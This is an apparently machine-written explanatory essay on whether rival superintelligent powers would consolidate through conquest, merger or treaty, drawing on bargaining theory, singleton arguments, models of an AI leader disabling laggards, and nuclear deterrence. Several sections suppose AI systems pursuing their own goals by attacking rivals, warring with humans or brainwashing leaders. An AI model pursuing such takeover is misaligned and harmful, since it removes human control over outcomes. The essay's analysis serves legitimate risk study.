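# Conquest, merger or treaty: how a world of rival superintelligent powers might consolidate

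## What would it mean for a world of rival AI powers to consolidate?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Several governments or companies might reach that level within months of each other, or one company might sell the technology to many buyers. Nobody would then be able to give everybody else orders, whereas much of the writing about superintelligence imagines a single system, under one owner or under nobody, deciding the future alone. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued for about twenty years over what would become of a world with several such powers. It might stay divided, or it might consolidate, meaning that the number of independent powers falls permanently or that the powers come under a common authority.

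The literature describes three routes to consolidation. Conquest means taking resources or control from a rival by force or the threat of force. In a merger, a single agent replaces two or more others, takes over everything they held, and pursues a compromise between their goals. A treaty leaves the parties separate, each with its own goals, but restricts what they do.

### The terms

A *power* is an actor strong enough that no other can simply dictate to it. China is one today, because its nuclear weapons limit what the United States could force it to do. Belgium was not one in 1914, when it refused the German army passage and Germany invaded anyway.

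A *multipolar world* has two or more powers and no authority above them. Europe in 1900 fits this definition, as does the Cold War, which scholars of international relations would call bipolar. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara on the web forum LessWrong, requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. A world republic that everyone had voted for would arguably pass that looser test despite having an authority at the top, so the stricter definition is safer.

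*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), calls the opposite case a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart.

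Bostrom also gives the example of a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents hold to the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts do better by joining, and it spreads to everyone without a leader. He counts this as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. A world in which all advanced cultures converge on the same values also counts, but a government of the whole Earth does not qualify if independent space colonies are within reach.

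For Bostrom, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The EA Forum entry on singletons uses a slightly different test, that humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Shared values could pass both tests, but they fit poorly with the clause about supremacy, because values can drift apart again and it is unclear what would stop them. That clause matters most for judging whether rival powers have really consolidated.

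Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, as reported in Katja Grace's reading-group notes *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The stock example is the American atomic monopoly after 1945, but readers who discussed Grace's notes disagreed about whether it qualifies. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived this as well. Whether a lead is decisive evidently depends as much on how much damage the losing side can absorb as on the size of the lead.

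EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that whether a technology confers such an advantage depends on the era, since one that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not do so now. It also cautions that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Russia, for example, could wreck a good part of the world tomorrow without being able to run it. An actor might also have the advantage and not use it, which is why Bostrom's book treats getting the advantage and using it to form a singleton as separate steps.

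The last term, *utility function*, comes from decision theory. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent acts to maximise the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gives the example of an AI that receives 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A guaranteed half of the universe is worth 0 to this AI, while a war with a 30% chance of winning the whole universe is worth 0.3, so it fights. A second AI, whose utility is the share of the universe it turns into paperclips, values the guaranteed half at 0.5 and the war at 0.3, so it settles. Both AIs want paperclips, but only the second accepts a peaceful division, so whether an AI fights can depend on how its utility varies with the amount it gets as much as on what it wants.

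### Where the routes overlap

A treaty could produce a singleton, since "treaty" describes how an order came about and "singleton" describes what stands at the top of it. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

To tell whether a treaty creates a singleton, it is useful to ask whether a party could leave and get away with it. Suppose that the United States, China and a third power set up a joint inspectorate by treaty. The inspectorate decides who may build how much computing hardware, and it has its own AI-run forces, stronger than those of all the signatories combined. The parties remain separate, each with its own laws and aims, but none of them can overturn the arrangement any more, so it is a singleton as well as a treaty. If the inspectorate had no forces and any party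 could leave on six months' notice, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the world would still be multipolar.

Nobody has come close to consolidating the world by that standard. Bostrom names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts at limited forms of world government, and both grew out of world wars. Japan and Germany left the League in 1933, and the United Nations gives its strongest members a veto.

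Conquest and merger also overlap. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog about how many agents might hold power after an AI takeoff, describes a negotiated surrender between two AIs, the weaker of which controls 30% of their combined resources. The stronger AI could fight for that share, or it could rewrite its own goals to spend between 0% and 30% of the combined resources on what the weaker one wanted, in return for control of everything. The result would have the form of a merger, with one agent and a compromise goal, but the threat of conquest would set the terms. If the stronger AI were certain to win, and fighting would destroy 10% of the combined resources, it would concede at most 10%, a third of the weaker AI's former share.

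A treaty can also rely on force. The same essay considers policing, where agents agree to punish anyone who seizes resources. Strong enough policing would make conquest infeasible, and the agents enforcing it would need the means to fight.

### States, firms and AI systems

Arguments about consolidation tend to slide between three kinds of actor, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

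John Draper, in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguishes between a state using a superintelligence to wage war for global domination and a superintelligence going to war on its own behalf. He adds that the first can turn into the second. While states remain in charge, the contenders have territory, populations, armies, and leaders who eventually die or lose office. Theories of why states fight therefore apply to them directly, as does the record of peace settlements and alliances. They cannot merge in the strict sense, because states such as the United States and China have no utility functions to average. The closest they could come is federation.

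The case for mergers between AIs began with an argument about firms. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, pointed out that two corporations with something to gain from each other can either trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing good deals because one side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of those costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests inside the larger company.

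Conquest is a poor model for firms, which have no armies and operate under some government's law. In the discussion under Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources unpunished. By the definition above, a firm becomes a power only when its own government can no longer tell it what to do. Until then, an AI laboratory is better counted as part of the strength of the state it is based in, though a state that depends on a laboratory may find it awkward to give it orders.

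Arguments from utility functions apply to AI systems with goals of their own. *Paths to singleton* explicitly assumes that agents behave as though they had utility functions, and that agents sharing a utility function coordinate so well that they can be treated as a single agent. Under these assumptions, a million copies of one AI are one power. But copies given different instructions may be several separate powers if they work against each other.

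Grace also points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. For example, a company might sell modified versions of its system to a wide range of organisations. In some sense its AI would then have taken over the world, but the decisions would still serve much of society. The number of leading models is therefore a poor guide to the number of powers, which depends on how many parties make the decisions.

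### How the debate developed

Bostrom set out the singleton hypothesis in a 2006 philosophy journal article, the written version of informal remarks he first made in 2002. The hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He considered the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not".

He gave several reasons. Human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make central control easier, although widespread cryptography might make it harder. A party with a large enough technological lead could stop everyone else from catching up. And a catastrophe could build support for a common authority, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend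 is the weakest of these reasons. Nation states can command their members, but most regional alliances and international bodies cannot, so the trend he extrapolates may already have changed direction.

He also did not assume that a singleton would be good. It could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble to colonise space. But a badly run state today has neighbours that can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better alternative, and a bad singleton would have none. With good enough surveillance and control of minds, it might last forever. Trying to create one by force against strong opponents would be dangerous, and he noted that trying to prevent one could be too.

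The paper left open how AI systems themselves might unite. In July 2008, on a mailing list called SL4, Dai suggested that AIs would find merging more efficient than trading, so any society of them might voluntarily become a singleton. By September, he had found cases in which two rational AIs would refuse to merge.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. The book is mainly about a single system that pulls ahead, but one chapter, the eleventh, covers multipolar outcomes. Much of that chapter is about wages, capital and population in an economy of machine workers. Bostrom ends it by asking whether a singleton could still form later, through a second technological leap or unification by treaty. In *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes on the chapter, Grace warns against reading the book's short treatment of multipolar outcomes as a sign of consensus, and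 names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that such outcomes are more likely.

Christiano also dissented. In a guest contribution to Grace's earlier notes, he argued that new technologies usually diffuse, and that even in wartime coalitions form and spread them until at most a handful of competing factions remain. That would also be consolidation, though not into a single power.

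Interest in a future with many AIs has since revived. Beren Millidge, who leans towards a lasting plurality of AIs, called this future "still fairly underexplored" in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He said that with a single AI, people at least know that the task is to align it, meaning to give it the right goals, but that they have no real clue what to do about trillions of competing AIs. Work on treaties has mostly addressed the stage before superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead safely. A treaty between powers that already hold superintelligence would have the harder task of restraining them.

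The revival is probably partly due to several AI laboratories now competing closely, whereas one used to be well ahead. The close race does not settle whether a single winner will emerge, because we would also expect close competition shortly before one laboratory pulled away.

If several parties did come to hold superintelligence, which of conquest, merger or treaty would be most likely to reduce their number? Would any of the three continue until only one power was left?

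## If war wastes resources, why would rational rivals fight?

Conquest needs no agreement from the loser, but war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Both would do better to agree in advance on whatever division they expect the war to produce, yet states still go to war. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) what could keep two rational governments from reaching such an agreement, and several writers on AI and war have built on his answer.

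### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fought, the winner would take the whole prize, A would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose resources worth 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A prefers any peaceful share above 60 per cent to war, and B prefers any share above 20 per cent. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80 per cent to war.

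Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general, it runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the costs of war to A and B. Its width is the total cost of the war. If A's chance rose to 0.9, the range would move up to between 80 and 100 per cent, but it would not disappear. A would still do better with a settlement inside the range than by fighting, even though it expects to gain more from war than the war would cost it. That expected gain is therefore not enough to explain why A would fight.

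The model measures each side's costs relative to what it stands to gain from winning. A bombing campaign that would be a large cost in a quarrel over fishing rights would be a small one in a quarrel over a continent. If each side's cost were a hundredth of the prize, A would insist on at least 69 per cent and B would concede at most 71, which leaves little room for error.

Fearon sets aside irrational leaders, as well as leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice. Private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes remain as possible reasons why rational states fail to reach a settlement they both prefer to war.

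### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. If each expects war losses worth 10 per cent of the prize, A will not accept less than 60 per cent and B will not accept less than 50, so no division satisfies both. With these losses, the two estimates must add up to more than 1.2 to rule out a deal, so moderate overconfidence does not prevent one.

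Disagreement alone does not explain a war between rational governments, though. Each knows that the other has information it lacks, and both would gain by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, so a weak government has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a strong one may have to hide its strength to use it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Russia's leaders would not have believed Japan if it had just told them its army was good, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without giving away the plan.

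War can also break out when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.7, but A does not know whether B's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 or 0.25 of the prize. B would accept a demand for 0.8 of the prize in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.95 only if its losses would be the higher figure. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of that, and expects 0.6 from war after its own losses, the larger demand has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845, which is better than a certain 0.8. A rational A therefore accepts a 30 per cent risk of war.

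Asking B would not help, because if A softened its demand whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would make the claim whether or not it was true. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. A threat is more believable if it involves a step that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising an army, but mobilising can itself bring on the war.

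A later article, *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that secrets explain some wars badly. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually understand each other's forces and determination well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Before the Second World War, better information made war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became readier to fight as it grew confident that nothing it could accept would satisfy him.

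### Deals that one side would later break

Powell argues that when power shifts quickly, one side may later have a reason to break a deal that both would accept today.

Suppose A and B are competing for an income of 1 in each of eleven periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 now, but after the first period it will fall to 0.4 and stay there, because B is growing. The winner keeps all the income from then on, and war costs each side a tenth of the income still to come. If A attacks now, it can expect 11 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 6.6.

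If A waits, B can give it at most the whole income in the first period, worth 1. From then on B would have a 0.6 chance of winning, so war would be worth 0.5 a period to B, and B would not settle for less. That leaves A with at most 0.5 in each of the ten remaining periods. Peace is worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides lose by fighting. If B could bind itself to give A 65 per cent of the income throughout, A would get 7.15 and B would get 3.85, compared with the 2.2 B expects from the war. The two sides have no secrets and agree on all the odds, and A would fight even if it did not fear a later attack by B. As Fearon says of preventive wars in general, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

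Under Powell's general condition, war follows if the rising side's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next by more than the surplus from peace. That surplus is what would remain of the prize after each side had received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, B's prospects improve by 2.8, from 2.2 to 5, and the surplus is 11 − 6.6 − 2.2 = 2.2, so war follows.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance falls in steps, to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.4. B can hand over the whole income for three periods before it reaches full strength, and A gets 3 + 8 × 0.5 = 7. That is more than the 6.6 A would get by attacking, so spreading the decline over three periods can prevent a war that a sudden decline would cause.

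Powell shows that an advantage in striking first creates a similar problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If A would win with probability 0.85 by attacking first but only 0.55 if B attacked first, A needs 75 per cent of the prize to hold back and B needs 35, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, since the one who gets shot cannot retaliate in the next round. Fearon doubts that this alone starts many wars, because the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and lived at peace. He finds it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

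A concession may shift power if the prize is a source of strength, such as a mountain pass or, in a contest between AI powers, a large data centre. If strength changes smoothly with each concession, a state can concede a little at a time and avoid war. War becomes certain only if a single concession greatly changes the odds of winning. On Powell's figures, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the concession would have to raise the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

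Peace can also be too expensive. If deterring B meant spending 15 per cent of the income on arms forever, a 70 per cent share would leave A with only 55 per cent, less than the 60 per cent it could expect from a war that might remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

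### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would become king of Spain. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could make war rational in principle but doubted that they often did, because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. He noted that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

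Powell denies that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. If A would win a war over a throne with probability 0.7, the rivals could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting. This would work even for Dai's paperclip AI that refuses a guaranteed half of the universe, since it values a 30 per cent chance of everything equally whether the chance comes from a draw or a war. But the loser of the draw may fight anyway, so indivisibility is a commitment problem too.

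Dai made much the same point in 2019, in the discussion under his post about how AIs might coordinate. One participant argued that war happens only if the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, because otherwise they would agree to avoid the losses of fighting. Common knowledge means that both sides know the odds, know that the other knows them, and so on. If AIs were better than people at establishing it, they should fight less.

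Dai replied that this assumes agreements can be enforced. Suppose both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A lost the roll, it would go to war anyway, and B's risk of conquest would have risen from 90 to 99 per cent. B might prefer to surrender if A compensated it for giving up its one-in-ten chance of avoiding conquest. Once A was in control, though, it could take back the compensation.

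Dai is right that common knowledge of the odds is not enough. Another participant added that the two sides must also know how much the war would waste, and the earlier example of the demand for 95 per cent supports this. But enforcement is not always necessary. If A and B could split the territory without changing their relative strength, a large enough share would keep A from attacking even if nobody enforced the deal. Without enforcement, the die roll fails because its loser gets nothing, and the surrender fails because B gives up its means of defence.

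### What superintelligence might change

Miscalculation is the cause of war that AI seems most likely to reduce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human judgement. It could also help states monitor arms control agreements, and might let them make binding commitments.

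Leaders' private gains might also matter less, depending on who the actors are. Powell shows how a government can prefer war because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that A would win with probability 0.7, and that whichever faction governs A keeps 80 per cent of what the country gets. The present government has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if there is peace, but a 90 per cent chance after a victory. It would need a settlement giving A about 83 per cent of the prize to do as well as it would by fighting, but B would concede at most 76 per cent. An AI pursuing its own goals has no office to lose, so this cause of war might not apply between AI systems. It would still apply between states as long as people with offices to lose made the decisions.

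AI could also make miscalculation worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise. One side may not know that a cyberattack crippled it before a confrontation. Both could then go to war expecting to win, and AI-generated propaganda and deception would make the truth harder to find. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects similar failures between AI systems and humans, because the two may analyse the same information in very different ways. He limits his argument to AIs with roughly human levels of power. As the gap in strength grows, the stronger side loses less by fighting, and at some point bargaining models stop being useful, much as they wouldn't help explain a person stepping on an anthill.

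Goldstein adds that enemies often contain a war by observing obvious limits, such as sparing each other's cities or treating prisoners decently. AI systems may have no cities to attack and nobody to capture, so humans fighting them might find no limit that both sides would respect. Two AI powers would at least be alike in what they have to protect.

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers AI systems acting for themselves. Such systems might let a rival inspect copies of them and report back only what the two sides needed to settle. If that worked, it would deal with bluffing and the fear of giving away a vulnerability. But it may be hard to verify that a rival has disclosed everything, and others may be able to discover a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight only through resource-intensive simulations.

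Clifton also describes a danger that better promises would not remove. Suppose A irrevocably commits to rejecting anything below 75 per cent and B to rejecting anything below 35 per cent, each betting that the other has demanded less. They fight, even though both would have been better off with any division giving A between 60 and 80 per cent. The ability to make unbreakable commitments could make such clashes more likely. One remedy might be to attach a fallback to each commitment, such as another round of bargaining if the demands are incompatible.

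Conflicting goals do not cause war by themselves, because two sides that want entirely different things can still divide the resources. The danger is greater if one side values the other's losses. If B counted every unit that A held as half a unit lost to itself, the largest share it would concede in the original example would fall from 80 per cent to about 73. If both sides cared as much about the other's losses as about their own gains, the only deal both would accept would give A 70 per cent. Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to be so spiteful that conflict leaves them no worse off by their own standards. But milder spite could arise in training if developers selected agents for doing better than their opponents rather than for doing well.

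Fast shifts in power are probably the greatest worry. In an intelligence explosion, where AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a state's position could change as abruptly as A's does in the eleven-period example. The size of the stakes would make this worse. If each side expected its losses from a war to equal only a hundredth of the prize's value, A would attack on learning that its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.7 to 0.64. If the expected losses were a tenth each, A would tolerate a fall to 0.5. If the prize included most of the reachable universe, a war that ruined the Earth might destroy less than a hundredth of its value. Powers that cared mainly about survival would give that loss much more weight, so they would accept a wider range of deals.

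Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would launch a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The first reason already looks weak, since they also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Nuclear weapons are a better reason for doubt, but Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

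The risk of war depends heavily on which abilities AI systems gain first. Clifton warns that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect a rival's workings or build successors bound to keep a promise. A system that could build such a successor might still hesitate if a rival would overtake it before the work was done. If power also shifted fastest in this early period, rivals would have the strongest reasons to attack when they were least able to make a lasting deal.

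## When could one AI power defeat or outgrow all the others?

Rival powers can bargain only while each has some leverage. A power with a large enough lead in AI might disable the others before they could defend themselves, or its economy might grow until theirs were tiny by comparison. Whether either happens depends mostly on how far behind the others are and how quickly they can catch up.

### A race between attack and defence

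The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an attack as a race between two AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is acting freely and can carry out an attack or a defence. The second system starts its takeoff later than the first, and they call this delay the lag time. After its takeoff, the leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable the laggard. The laggard, after its own takeoff, prepares a defence that would make the attack fail. The leader ends up alone if

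attack time < lag time + defence time.

The length of the takeoff makes no difference because it is the same for both powers in the model. Suppose the lag is 51 days, an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defence takes 50. The leader strikes 100 days after the end of its own takeoff, one day before the laggard would have been ready. If a shortage of computing power made both tasks take 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150, but the laggard would be ready on day 126. Slowing both sides' preparations therefore helps the laggard, as long as the lag doesn't grow too.

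Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible orderings of the three times. Their example is someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack or a defence to take days.

| Order, longest time first | Assumed probability | Does the leader end up alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
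| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. These cases have a combined probability of 0.92, and the leader would also win some of the others, so its overall chance of winning is at least 0.92.

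These probabilities are assumptions, not estimates from data, and one of them, the probability that the lag is longer than the attack, accounts for 0.91 of the 0.92. Someone who expected a close race would get a very different answer from the same model. In another example, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each, and the leader's chance of ending up alone is about 0.003.

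Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean provisionally towards the higher figures, partly because a cyberattacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. But a defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws may have the advantage, so it isn't obvious that superintelligent hacking would favour attackers.

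A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving the laggard alone at 0.6, and a failed attack at 0.2. It attacks if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If retaliation made failure worth −1, the leader would need a chance above 80 per cent. If its chance of winning were 92 per cent, failure would have to be worth less than −4 to deter it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that letting either AI choose between attack and defence changes little. The laggard's attack works only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the laggard has no defence while it prepares the attack. They expect uncertainty about who is ahead to matter more. An AI that might be the laggard is less sure its own attack would succeed and has more reason to fear another AI's, so defence becomes more attractive.

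Additional rivals also make conquest harder, because the leader has to divide its resources and beat every one of them. If it had an independent 92 per cent chance against each of five rivals, it would beat all five only 66 per cent of the time. But the chances might not be independent, because one flaw could disable every rival that ran similar software. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a variety of designs would make it harder to defeat all the rivals.

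The model also assumes that the AIs can't bargain. The paper predicts that two of Fearon's causes of war, private information and commitment problems, would get in the way of a deal, though it accepts that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep its word. If bargaining is possible, the 0.92 is closer to the chance that an attack would work than to the chance that one AI will eliminate the other.

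### Would nuclear weapons protect the laggard?

States with nuclear weapons have an option that the laggard in this model lacks, because they can retaliate after an attack with whatever weapons survive it. This is called a second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify attacking first:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

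Here *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the loss from the attempt itself. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth about 12. At 50 per cent it needs one worth 102. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every domain.

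Fearon rejects that assumption in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this kind of deterrent, the leading AI power would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably do either.

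A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A plan with 1,000 essential steps, each independent and 99.9 per cent reliable, would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, or by cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities instead. Fearon admits, though, that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

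His argument applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear forces. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without such forces, so a leading AI power might conquer much of the world and still face a few nuclear powers.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. A country that leads in AI might cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with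 satellites and underwater drones to find and follow submarines.

A tenfold saving looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating them would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from parts and manufacturing. He expects some savings there, because much of the price of a specialised component pays for design and testing.

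Submarines are probably the hardest part of the problem. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one probably couldn't win in any meaningful sense. He added that the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. It never attacked, so better tracking alone evidently doesn't make a first strike attractive. His co-author Nikita Lalwani conceded that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation.

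Fearon's case is weakest on speed, because countermeasures take time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, under construction since 2020 and due for completion in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated research, an attacker might find a way to defeat such a vessel long before anyone could replace it. The essay *superintelligence vs the second strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would mostly give a state more time, and that a state unable to develop or deploy its own AI could do nothing useful with that time.

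An AI system acting for itself might also be harder to deter than a state. One reader of that essay suggested that an AI could restore itself from backups, and so might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side as long as the enemy lost everything. *D* in the formula would then be small, and an attack would be worth trying even with a much lower chance of success.

Fearon's argument is therefore most convincing when the leading power is a state that pulls ahead over a decade or more, while rivals with capable AI of their own can see it happening. Even then, national leaders may trust their deterrents less than he does. Rendall and colleagues think unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the mere impression that a rival could locate a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

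### Growing without war

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate without attacking anyone. At present, economies grow roughly exponentially, and two that both grow at 3 per cent a year keep the same relative size. Once machines can do mental and physical work, a country could use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce the output to build still more. Its growth would speed up as it got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

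He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate equals *k* times the current size, so when the economy doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too.

Suppose two economies start at sizes 60 and 40, and each grows at a yearly rate of *k* times its current size, with *k* = 0.001. At first they grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 15 years the larger has reached 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 per cent, although the smaller one has more than doubled and has lost nothing to it.

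The equation can't hold for long, since it makes the larger economy infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, but Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth. An economy that is 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3 per cent growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival.

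Countries that trade extensively, however, grow more like a single economy. If the two economies in the example traded extensively, the leader's share would stay near 60 per cent. A country with less than half of world output would do worse by cutting itself off from the rest. With the same *k* and a world economy of 100, an isolated country that started at 25 would have less than 5 per cent of world output after 12 years.

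So the leader needs more than half of world output to begin with, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and calculates that a similar increase in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70 per cent. The precedent is weak, since his figures for Britain cover 1500 to 1900 and end at only 8 per cent. A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would start much closer to the threshold, since by his numbers they already produce about half of world output. But a bloc that won might later split in the same way.

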